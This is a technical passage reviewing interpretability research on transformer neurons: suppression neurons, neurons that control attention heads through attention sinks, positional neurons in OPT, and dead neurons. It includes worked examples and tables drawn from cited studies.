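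Someone who judges a token detector by what activates it might also make a less serious mistake. The top examples for the "school" neuron correctly suggest that it has to do with schools, and the key-value view would predict that it promotes "district". The interpreter would miss that the neuron removes "school", but with a year neuron they would get the main effect backwards.

The evidence for what token detectors do is weaker. The "school" detector is in layer 10 of 64, so more than 50 later layers can use or change what it writes. Voita and colleagues inferred its effect from its weights and did not ablate it. Its negative weights on "school" could have other uses, such as marking for later layers that a neuron has already processed the word.

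Voita and colleagues also describe the layers as behaving like an ensemble, but in a different sense from Gurnee and colleagues. In the 66-billion-parameter model, the detectors in any one layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, while those in all layers together cover more than 10,000. Each layer's detectors mostly cover tokens that the layers below don't. The year neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' ensemble hypothesis, by contrast, all estimate the same thing.

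### Where suppression neurons sit

To see how the kinds of neuron vary with depth, Gurnee and colleagues studied five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. For every neuron, they calculated the kurtosis and skew of the cosines between w_out and each token's unembedding vector. In all five models, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the network. At the very end, there was a sudden shift to a much larger number of suppression neurons.

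GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode and score tokens, which might have produced this pattern artificially. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which use separate matrices, and found largely the same results.

Lad and colleagues extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. The share of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers and then declined, and suppression neurons were densest in the last few layers of every model. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of neurons per layer were classed as prediction neurons and 25% as suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia.

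From these counts and other evidence, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages. The first combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the second builds up features of the text. In the third, prediction neurons turn those features into candidates for the next token, and in the last, suppression neurons help to finalize the distribution. They tracked the prediction with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer as if it were the last. The intermediate prediction began to approach the final one quickly at about the depth where prediction neurons appeared, and kept approaching it, sometimes even faster, after those neurons became less common. Both findings fit the proposed stages, but they show only that the prediction and the neuron counts change at similar depths, not that the neurons cause the prediction to change.

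The concentration in late layers may also partly reflect how the test works. It compares a neuron's output weights with the unembedding, so it can find only neurons that write in directions tied to the output vocabulary. A neuron halfway through the network could make year tokens less likely by changing what later layers do, and its kurtosis might look ordinary. The counts therefore cover only direct suppression, which is easier to detect near the output.

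Looped models pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before producing an output. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons in several of these models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), and found patterns that tend to mirror those of ordinary models. Most of the looped models have a few final layers outside the loop that run only once, and both kinds of neuron tend to be in those layers. ByteDance's Ouro has no such layers, and both kinds are inside its repeated block.

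A suppression neuron's role is harder to determine in Ouro because the model reuses its layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and was trained with four passes through them. On the last pass, a suppression neuron near the end of the block directly lowers the logits of the tokens it suppresses. On the first three, its update goes back into the first layer and through the whole block again. Blayney and colleagues found that on later passes the early layers move the residual stream out of the form used to predict the next token, which could undo or transform what the neuron wrote. The kurtosis and skew test can't distinguish these cases because the neuron's output weights are the same on every pass.

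### Does suppression sharpen or flatten the prediction?

Lad and colleagues call the last stage "residual sharpening", but they acknowledge that suppression neurons could make a prediction either more or less concentrated. Lowering the logits of weak candidates leaves more probability for the favourite, while lowering the favourite's logit brings it closer to its rivals. The year example shows both effects. In each row of the table, the neuron lowers the logits of all years by 1:

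| Probability of a year | Entropy of "year or not" (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.20 → 0.38 |
| 0.60 → 0.36 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.29 |

The same update nearly doubles the entropy when a year is almost certain and reduces it by about two fifths when a year is a weak candidate. The probability changes most in the middle row, but the entropy hardly changes there. The full next-token entropy also depends on how evenly the model spreads its probability among individual years and among the alternatives. As with token frequency neurons, the effect on confidence therefore depends on what the rest of the network predicts.

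The logit lens results from Lad and colleagues are similarly mixed. In some models, including Pythia, the entropy of the intermediate prediction sometimes rises in the last layers, which they interpret as a sign that the model is toning down overconfident predictions. The published version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), instead emphasizes the suppression of irrelevant features in its description of the final stage.

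These measurements cover whole layers, so they can't isolate the effect of suppression neurons. The last layers also contain attention heads, neurons that promote tokens, and entropy neurons, which change confidence through the normalization. Any of these could produce a late rise in entropy. Ablating only the suppression neurons and measuring the change in entropy would be a better test, but Lad and colleagues didn't run it.

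Flattening seems plausible, at least for the year neurons. They fire more when a year follows, and in many of those cases a year is probably already the most likely next token. A neuron that mainly removed unsuitable candidates would instead fire when its tokens had some probability but rarely came next. Comparing a neuron's activation with the probability the model gives its tokens just before the neuron acts would help show whether flattening or removal is more common.

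*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence for flattening. It reports that the final layer often suppresses the correct answer, and interprets this as a way to avoid overconfidence. The paper suggests that the final MLP block moves the residual stream towards the average output over the training corpus. Subtracting an estimate of this constant push reduced the suppression of correct answers in various models and tasks. But the researchers tested their explanation of the final MLP only in the GPT-2 family and call it anecdotal. A constant push towards an average also seems more likely to come from neurons that promote common tokens than from neurons that suppress a specific group.

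### Suppression of correct answers in letter counting

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied a case where late layers seem to make answers worse. They gave Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected by chance. Yet linear probes on the residual stream at the end of the word usually recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy. The probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information had been lost by then.

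Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP block, 9 at the last layer's attention heads and 8 at the last MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP block accounted for nearly all the late widening, adding about 7.5 points. The researchers call these components negative circuits. They found similar patterns in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in versions trained to follow instructions.

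The late layers clearly contribute to the wrong answers, but suppression neurons may not be responsible. The experiment measured whole MLP blocks and attention layers rather than individual neurons. It also used only prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to gain its lead over the correct one somewhere in the model.

The measure also can't distinguish lowering one logit from raising another. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to most of these prompts, whatever the correct count. Suppose "1" and "2" each start with a probability of 50% and the correct answer is "2". The probability of "2" would fall to 27% whether prediction neurons raised the logit of "1" by 1 or suppression neurons lowered the logit of "2" by 1. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to look at the output weights and activations of individual neurons in the last MLP block.

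## Neurons that switch attention heads off

Most of the neurons described so far change the prediction directly, by moving particular logits or rescaling all of them. A neuron can also act less directly, by controlling how much an attention head contributes. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that appear to switch a head off by pushing its attention onto the BOS token, where there is usually almost nothing to copy.

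### How a head can do nothing

An attention head computes a query q from the residual stream at the current position, and a key k and a value v at every position it can read. The dot product of the query with a position's key gives that position a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

A_s = exp(q · k_s / √d) / Σ_t exp(q · k_t / √d)

Here A_s is the weight on position s, and d is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2 Medium. The head then adds the weighted sum of its values to the residual stream, after multiplying them by an output matrix W_O:

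o = Σ_s A_s W_O v_s

Softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, so attention weights always add up to one. A head therefore can't give zero weight to every position, even when it has nothing useful to copy, as when an induction head reads a token that has never occurred before. In trained models, such heads tend to place their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports that Barbero and colleagues measured almost 80% of attention on the BOS token in Llama 3 405B, and describes this as an approximate "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

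The idea predates these models and appears in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), which studied BERT, a model that reads whole passages instead of predicting the next token. Heads with a specific function attended to a separator token when that function wasn't needed, and changing the attention to this token hardly changed the output.

Attending to a sink silences a head only if the head copies very little from it. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector W_O v_BOS is the same for every prompt, because the BOS token always comes first and later text can't influence it. In the median head, this vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

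Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.2 on the BOS token and 0.8 on everything else. Raising the BOS score (after division by √d) by 3 multiplies the odds of BOS by e³, or about 20, so the weights become 0.83 and 0.17. If the BOS token contributes almost nothing to the head's output, that output shrinks almost fivefold. The proportions among the other tokens stay the same, so a token that had half of the 0.8 now has half of the 0.17.

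A head that is already mostly on can't increase its output much. Lowering the BOS score by 3 in the same example raises the weight on other tokens from 0.8 to 0.99, which increases the output by less than a quarter.

High attention to the first token doesn't always mean that a head is off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks with values near zero from "broadcast" sinks, whose values are about as large as those of ordinary tokens. A head that attends to a broadcast sink sends the same content to many positions. Also, 19.4 is a median, so the contrast is weaker than that in half of GPT-2 Medium's heads.

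### Scoring neurons by their effect on the BOS token

A neuron's output changes the queries that later heads compute at the same position. To find neurons that might switch a head off, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a score for each pair of neuron and head:

h = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS

In this score, w_out is scaled to length 1 so that a neuron can't score highly just by having large weights. W_Q is the head's query matrix, which turns the neuron's output into a change in the query, and k_BOS is the head's key for the BOS token. The dot product of the change in the query with this key gives the change in the raw attention score for BOS. A positive h suggests that the neuron increases attention to BOS and reduces the head's output (an attention deactivation neuron), and a negative h suggests the opposite (an attention activation neuron).

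The size of the effect also depends on how active the neuron is and how large its weights are. If s is the scale of the normalization before the head, and the neuron changes s very little, then

change in BOS score ≈ a × ‖w_out‖ × h / (s × √d)

With d = 64, a rise of 3 in the score that softmax receives requires a rise of 24 in the raw dot product.

The score h is only a rough guide, because softmax depends on the differences between attention scores. If a neuron raises the attention scores of BOS and all other tokens equally, the attention weights don't change. Each neuron also has a separate h for every later head. A neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium comes before 304 heads, and it could weaken the output of some while strengthening that of others.

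### Neuron L4.3594

L4.3594 is the layer-4 neuron with the highest score for L5H0 (head 0 in layer 5). Gurnee and colleagues tested it with path ablation, removing the neuron's output from L5H0's input at the current position and leaving it in place everywhere else. They then measured the head's attention to BOS and the length of its output vector. They sampled tokens from the second half of the context to avoid misleading effects from short contexts.

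When the neuron's activation was positive, removing its contribution made head L5H0 attend less to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token and increased the norm of the head's output. The neuron therefore normally suppresses L5H0. Gurnee and colleagues give five more examples of neurons that activate or deactivate heads.

This is good evidence that L4.3594 affects the head in the expected way, but the test was not very demanding. The neuron had the highest score of the 4,096 in its layer, and removing a vector that raises the BOS score will usually lower attention to BOS. The experiment mainly rules out the possibility that the neuron raises the other tokens' scores as much as the BOS score.

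Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on L5H0's output, but not whether quietening the head changes the model's predictions. They also did not establish what kinds of text make L4.3594 fire or what L5H0 does when it is on, and they did not estimate how many of the model's 98,304 neurons control attention strongly enough to affect its behaviour.

### Why examples and logits miss the role

L4.3594 stops an attention head from copying something, but the passages that most activate the neuron don't show what the head would otherwise have copied. If those passages were all lists of ingredients, an interpreter would label it an ingredient neuron. Another neuron with a negative h could fire on the same lists and switch the same head on.

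The neuron's direct effect on the logits would not reveal this role either, because h depends on the head's query matrix and its BOS key, not on the unembedding. A neuron can have a large h without favouring or suppressing any recognizable group of tokens.

The neuron's indirect effect on the logits has no fixed direction. If the head would have copied "Smith", switching the head off lowers the logit of "Smith". In the next sentence, it might lower the logit of "Paris" instead. A single list of promoted and suppressed tokens can't describe this effect, so the kurtosis and skew test for suppression neurons would miss it. A researcher can find evidence of the neuron's role in the weights, but only by combining the neuron's weights with those of the right head.

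### Neurons that create the sink

L4.3594 changes the query at the position a head attends from. Other neurons act at the first position, where they help produce the key that attracts attention.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*) searched for such neurons by finding those that add the longest vectors to the residual stream at the BOS token, then setting these candidates' activations to zero. In Llama-2 7B, they identified neurons 7890 and 10411, both in layer 1. Without the neurons they identified, the first token's residual stream lost much of its unusual length. They also found one or two such "sink neurons" in an early layer of Llama-1 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B.

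Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, arrived at neuron 7890 from its weights, because its input weights are exceptionally large. They traced its effect in three steps:

1. The neuron fires extremely strongly on the first token and hardly at all on later ones.
2. Most of its output weights are near zero, but a few are large. The first token's residual stream therefore acquires a few enormous entries, which researchers call massive activations. After the next normalization, the largest entry is 263 times the average.
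3. These entries dominate the normalized vector, so it is almost the same whatever the first token is. Heads in the next layer compute a nearly constant key from it, and many of their queries point towards that key.

The first token stands out because it can attend only to itself, so its early attention output comes from a single value vector, while later tokens receive an average of many. When Li and colleagues prevented the token at index 10 from attending to anything earlier, it also became an attention sink.

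Yona and colleagues found that the sink neurons also fire on long runs of one repeated token, about 1,000 repeats in Llama-2 7B. An average of identical values looks much like a single value, so the early layers can't easily distinguish the end of such a run from the start of a text.

In ordinary text, nearly all the top examples for neuron 7890 would be first tokens. "Fires at the start of a text" would accurately describe its trigger, but not its influence on where heads in later layers attend for the rest of the text. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 BOS neurons in GPT-2. Some of these may help create the sink, though the researchers didn't test this.

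### Sinks without sink neurons

Massive activations and attention sinks usually appear together. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the normalization and MLP block in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B produce the massive activation, and that sinks begin in the next layer. But several experiments show that a model can have sinks without massive activations, or even without any MLP neurons.

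Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio, which reflects how many heads attend heavily to a sink, was 46.0% in the standard model. Adding a second normalization after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but lowered the sink ratio only to 44.7%. Replacing every MLP block with more attention raised the ratio to 73.9%.

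The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm provide similar evidence. Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the first token's residual stream in the original GPT-2 Medium jumps from about 500 to 3,600, mostly because of attention in layer 3. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. But the sink rate, here the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention, fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Some of this drop could come from extra training that the original model did not receive.

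Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, ran 50 prompts through a Qwen3 model. The extreme activation appeared abruptly in layer 6 for every prompt. The attention sink formed in layer 7 for 40 prompts but in layer 3 for the other 10, so in those 10 the activation came too late to have caused the sink.

In GPT-2 Small, MLP neurons are only part of the mechanism. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position:

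| Intervention | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's identity | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position encoding of position 2 | 0.017 |

The sink depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on which token is there. The first MLP block turns that position into a strong signal. Each head also adds a constant query bias to every query, and this bias points towards the first position's key. This suggests that many heads are off by default. If so, activation neurons might matter more than deactivation neurons, because a head that is off has more room to increase its output than to reduce it. Ran-Milo and colleagues didn't examine individual neurons, so this remains speculation. They also note that other architectures lack at least one of these components and still form sinks.

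### Are sinks really switches?

The best evidence that neurons switch attention heads off comes from models with an explicit switch. Sun and colleagues added gates, which are learned multipliers that can shrink the output of attention. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Gate | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per head, set by the current residual stream | 6.4% | 10.1 |
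| One per channel, set by the current residual stream | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One per head, fixed | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Set by the token's embedding only | 31.1% | 10.0 |

When a gate could respond to the context, the model formed almost no attention sinks and predicted text equally well. Fixed gates made little difference to the sinks, so adding a multiplier isn't enough by itself to remove them. We would expect this if sinks serve to turn heads up or down from token to token.

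Gates don't always remove sinks so completely, though. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating reduced the attention the sink received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but left its location largely unchanged. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes using an extra learned logit in each head's softmax, instead of a gate, to absorb attention. The first token still remained the main sink in some heads, possibly because the extra logit is fixed, whereas the BOS score can vary with the query.

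Two other results fit the switching account. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads with high BOS attention, particularly in deeper layers, had little effect on a broad exam-style benchmark. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that, under certain geometric conditions, an optimal transformer can switch a head off completely only by sending all the head's attention to BOS. Those conditions rule out mixing other tokens' values so that they cancel. The proof concerns idealized models, and heads in real models are often only partly off.

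Sinks may be most useful for reducing attention to distant text. When Sun and colleagues trained a model only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of preceding context, the sink ratio fell to 13.0%. They argue that sinks help a head focus on nearby words when the rest of the context isn't informative.

This evidence makes it plausible that neurons such as L4.3594 switch attention heads off, but it doesn't show how much influence individual neurons have. A head's query depends on the whole residual stream, including the token's embedding and the output of earlier heads, so a head could be switched off without any single neuron contributing much. The BOS score could also miss some of the neurons involved. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can also absorb spare attention, and a neuron that directs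 a head's attention to a comma might have an ordinary h.

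## Positional neurons: firing by place in the sequence

Sink neurons fire at the first token of a text. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that fire over other parts of the sequence as well. Whether one of these positional neurons fires depends mostly or entirely on the current token's position, rather than on what the tokens are. They found these neurons while counting dead neurons, which never fire on the test data. Some neurons fired only at the first few positions, whatever the kind of text.

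Before the first layer, OPT models and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each token's position to that token's embedding, a method called absolute position encoding. An early neuron can therefore fire by position if its input weights match some of these vectors.

### Measuring dependence on position

Voita and colleagues ran the models on passages of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. They then calculated the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires:

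I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p ln(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) ln((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions, f_p is how often the neuron fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0, and the highest possible score is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Voita and colleagues selected neurons that scored above 0.05.

Suppose a neuron always fires in the first half of the positions and never in the second. Its overall frequency is 0.5, so every position contributes ln(1/0.5), and the score is 0.69. If it instead fires 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second, every position contributes 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), which is only 0.02. The test would not select this neuron. A few more cases show what the threshold lets through:

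| When the neuron fires | Score (nats) | Selected? |
|---|---|---|
| Always in one half, never in the other | 0.69 | Yes |
| 66% of the time in one half, 34% in the other | 0.052 | Yes |
| 60% of the time in one half, 40% in the other | 0.020 | No |
| Only at the first 18 positions | 0.050 | Yes, just |
| Only at the first position | 0.004 | No |

(Voita and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithm. Base 2 would make every score 44% higher, which changes none of these results.)

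For the neuron in the second row, position removes only about 7.5% of the uncertainty about whether it fires, so the rest must depend on the text. Voita and colleagues say the selected neurons' activation frequency depends on position rather than content, but that description is reliable only for neurons well above the threshold. The test also misses some neurons that depend only on position. For example, a neuron that fires at exactly the first ten positions would fail the test, even though neurons of this kind prompted the search.

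### Four types in OPT

Voita and colleagues sorted the selected neurons by plotting how often each one fires at each position:

| Type | Pattern across positions |
|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Switches on and off repeatedly as the position increases |
| Two-sided | Always fires in some range and never in another, usually with a single cutoff |
| One-sided | Reaches only one extreme: there is a range where it always fires, or one where it never does |
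| Other | Depends strongly on position but reaches neither extreme |

Each type has strong and weak versions. A strong oscillatory neuron fires if and only if the position falls in a particular set of ranges. Its pattern is the same on Wikipedia, mathematics and code, which is good evidence that the text doesn't affect whether it fires. Results from only one kind of text would have been less convincing, since passages of one kind may tend to have similar content at similar positions.

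The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strong oscillatory neurons. Their ranges are similar but shifted relative to one another. Together they cover every position, and none is redundant. Neurons with overlapping ranges can together locate a token more precisely than any one of them can alone. If one neuron fires at positions 1 to 1,000 and another at 501 to 1,500, the four combinations of on and off divide the first 2,000 positions into blocks of 500.

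Larger models encode exact position less. Oscillatory neurons are the most common type in models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters, and larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, two-sided neurons also disappear and one-sided neurons become more common. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position.

Larger models may instead spread the same information over more neurons. The test scores neurons one at a time, so it would reject every neuron with the 60/40 pattern. Yet counting how many of a hundred such neurons fire would identify the correct half about 98% of the time, if their errors were independent. Predicting position from a whole layer at once, in models of each size, would help decide between the two explanations.

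Positional neurons also become common twice, once in the first third of the network's layers and again in the remaining layers, where their patterns are weaker. Voita and colleagues hypothesize, based on where these neurons are, that the model first uses position to detect short local patterns and later to handle longer contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the mutual-information test on their GPT-2 models and found similar neurons with various positional patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. They point out that such neurons are somewhat unexpected. If a neuron's activation depends only on position, its update does too, and the model could have learned to include that update in the position vectors it adds at the start. One possible advantage of using a neuron is that its update reaches only the layers after it, while a vector added before the first layer reaches every attention head.

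### Models without position encoding

Some transformers receive no position vectors and still learn about position. Voita and colleagues suspected that positional neurons were responsible, so they trained two 125-million-parameter models on OpenWebText, one with position encoding and one without. The model without it also developed many strong positional neurons, but no oscillatory ones. Its neurons showed more general patterns instead, such as firing only before or only after a certain position.

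This information likely comes from the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets 1/10 of the attention at position 10 and 1/1,000 at position 1,000. A neuron that responds to this share can fire only when the share is above or below a cutoff. Late positions are much harder to tell apart, because the share changes by about 9% between positions 10 and 11 but by only 0.1% between 1,000 and 1,001.

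Two other studies fit this account. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that only the initial tokens carry position information after the first layer, and that later tokens acquire distinct positional components over several layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes small models trained on sequences where the useful information tended to be at the beginning or the end. Models with a causal mask but no position encoding learned a bias only towards the beginning, while those with position encoding could learn a bias towards either end.

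The model without position encoding might also lack oscillatory neurons because it was not trained for long enough. Voita and colleagues examined the model with position encoding after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had strong positional patterns each time, but oscillatory neurons only at 300,000. They trained the model without position encoding for 300,000 batches too, so if it learns position more slowly, training may have ended before oscillatory neurons appeared.

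### Models with rotary encoding

Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each attention head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Position then affects their dot product only through the distance between the two tokens. RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream, so a neuron in such a model can fire by position only if earlier layers have written position there. No published study appears to have run the mutual-information test on a rotary model, but there is evidence about how much position information its neurons could use.

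Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for traces of absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They predicted each head's attention scores from the distance between tokens, then measured how much more of the variance they could explain by adding the tokens' absolute positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gain was 0.296 for queries at the first five positions, 0.032 at positions 12 to 24, and 0.003 beyond position 200. Removing the causal mask cut the average gain across heads to between 9% and 35% of its original value, depending on the model.

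In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a signal that could contribute to this. Attention output vectors get shorter further into the text because each token averages over more values, which increasingly cancel. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the length of the first attention layer's output drops from 0.87 at the first token to 0.66 eight tokens later, but only to 0.59 after another 56. This difference could make neurons respond differently at the start of a text than in the rest, but it would be a poor guide to position further on.

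*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes probes trained to predict a token's position from its hidden state in encoders, which process a whole passage at once and have no causal mask. The probes explained 99% of the variance in the first two layers with absolute encoding, but at most 32% in any layer with rotary encoding. Rotary encoding alone evidently leaves little information about absolute position in the residual stream for a neuron to respond to.

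These results suggest that neurons in rotary language models can easily mark the start of a text but are less likely to behave like OPT's ten oscillatory neurons. The known examples do mark the start. They include the sink neurons and neuron 912 in the first MLP block of Llama-2 7B, whose gate Yona and colleagues found perfectly separates first tokens from later ones. But a neuron that looks purely positional on ordinary text may be detecting something else. Sink neuron 7890 also fires on long repeats, and Li and colleagues' experiment, which stopped a later token from attending backwards, suggests that the real trigger is an attention output that mixes in no other tokens.

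The first token's identity could matter too, because it is usually the same BOS token. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS token in Llama-3.2-1B with a random uncommon one, the attention sink at the first position almost vanished. Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from the same model and found the sink nearly intact from the third layer on, where about 91% of heads still gave the first token over 30% of their attention. Judging by their figures, the sink disappeared in the first two layers, so the two results might be consistent if Ruscio and colleagues measured an early layer. In Mistral 7B, the sink rate fell from 87% to 2% without the BOS token, so the trigger in that model seems to be the token, not the position.

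### Do positional neurons refute the key-value view?

Voita and colleagues argue that positional neurons don't fit the view of MLP blocks as key-value memories, in which each key matches a pattern in the text and each value favours certain next tokens. A strong positional neuron fires at the same positions regardless of the text, so its key matches no textual pattern. They add that these neurons' values don't seem to encode meaningful distributions over the vocabulary.

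The argument about keys is convincing because the ten neurons in OPT's second layer include several clear counterexamples to the claim that every key matches a textual pattern. They don't refute the more general idea of a lookup table, since a positional neuron still detects a property of its input and adds a fixed vector in response. The key-value view could still hold if keys can match positions as well as text. Positional neurons are also rare, making up about 0.3% of the 3,072 neurons in that layer. Geva and colleagues found textual patterns for all 160 neurons they sampled, but their sample may have included no strong positional neuron.

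The argument about values is weaker, because many of the positional neurons are in early layers. Values in the lower layers of Geva and colleagues' model rarely predicted the next token either, so an unreadable value doesn't distinguish positional neurons from other early neurons. The value may be unreadable only because later layers use the neuron's update before it can affect the output.

### A clear trigger that top examples hide

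Strong positional neurons have some of the clearest triggers in this literature. "Fires at positions 500 to 700" is short, precise and easy to check. But the usual method, reading short excerpts around the tokens that activate a neuron most, would probably miss this trigger, because those tokens have only their position in common and the excerpts don't show it. If the researcher feeds the model 64-token excerpts, a neuron that fires only at positions 500 to 700 never fires and looks dead. Plotting activation against position immediately reveals the pattern, but the researcher has to think to do it.

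The top examples could even suggest a false theme. Voita and colleagues recorded whether each neuron fired but not how strongly, so their data don't rule out a positional neuron that fires slightly more strongly on, say, legal text within its range. Its top examples would then all be legal passages, and an interpreter would call it a legal neuron even though it fires on every kind of text.

The main difficulty with positional neurons is finding the trigger. A researcher who plots activation against position can describe almost perfectly when such a neuron fires, so positional neurons are weaker evidence against inferring roles from triggers than year-suppressing neurons, whose trigger suggests the wrong effect. But even a perfect description of the trigger can leave the neuron's role unknown. Knowing that a neuron fires at positions 500 to 700 doesn't reveal whether later attention heads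 use it to find nearby tokens, whether it corrects for a side effect of long contexts, or whether anything uses it at all.

Voita and colleagues ran no interventions on these neurons, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so in a language model. The nearest causal test used image models, which divide a picture into patches. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder found about 20 features for particular rows and columns in models with absolute encoding. Setting these features to zero removed spatial structure from every later block, and moving them between patches lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Models with rotary encoding had no comparable features. The result makes it plausible that later layers in OPT use position signals. However, autoencoder features can combine many neurons, and the ones found here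 could simply reflect the position vectors that the model adds at the start.

A similar swap would test the ten neurons in OPT's second layer. A researcher could take their activations at position 300 and insert them at position 900, leaving the text and the rest of the network unchanged. If later attention heads behaved as they normally do at position 300, and swapping ten random neurons had no such effect, the neurons' role would be to supply later layers with the token's position. The researcher would need to swap all ten together, because changing only one could produce a combination of activations that matches no real position.

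A null result would be harder to interpret because the original position vector would still be in the residual stream at position 900, and later layers might read position from it. The experiment would work better in the model trained without position encoding, which has no such vector, although its later layers could still get some position information from the causal mask. Comparing each neuron's output weights with the query and key matrices of later heads, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the BOS token, would show which heads to watch.

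## Dead neurons: units that never fire on the test data

Many neurons in OPT never fired when Voita and colleagues ran the model on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, legal documents, medical abstracts, mathematics problems and code. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead in this sense. Each layer has 36,864 neurons, according to *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), so a single layer can contain more than 25,800 dead ones.

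The dead neurons are all in the first half of the network. Larger models tend to have more of them, and their other neurons fire less often.

Two models complicate the trend with size. The 350-million-parameter model has no dead neurons. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block, while the other OPT models apply it before, and Voita and colleagues think this explains the difference. That is plausible, but they have only one such model. The other is OPT-66B. *GPTQ* (2022), which compresses models by storing their weights less precisely, found that larger models were generally easier to compress, but OPT-66B was an exception. It tentatively attributes this to dead units in the early layers. The 70% figure may therefore partly reflect something unusual about OPT-66B's training run.

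### Sparse layers and dead neurons

A layer is sparse if most of its neurons are off on a typical token. This is normal in ReLU models. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that only 3.0% of activations in the language model T5-Base were above zero, and that larger models were sparser. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand adds to this sparsity but is not dead.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, measured both properties in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer:

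| Layer | Neurons active on an average token | Neurons active at least once in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% |

Average sparsity is a poor guide to the number of dead neurons. The last layer is sparser than the first on an average token, but nearly all its neurons fire at some point, while the first layer repeatedly uses the same small group.

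### Three meanings of "dead"

People call a neuron dead if it can't fire on any input, if nobody has seen it fire, or if it makes no difference to the model. Voita and colleagues showed only that the neurons they called dead didn't fire in their sample. Those neurons may be unable to fire, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear there.

For some neurons, the weights alone could settle whether firing is possible. LayerNorm gives its output a length of at most √d, where d is the number of entries, before it applies its learned factors γ and adds its learned constants β. The input to a neuron's activation function can therefore never exceed

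√d × ‖γ ⊙ w_in‖ + β · w_in + b

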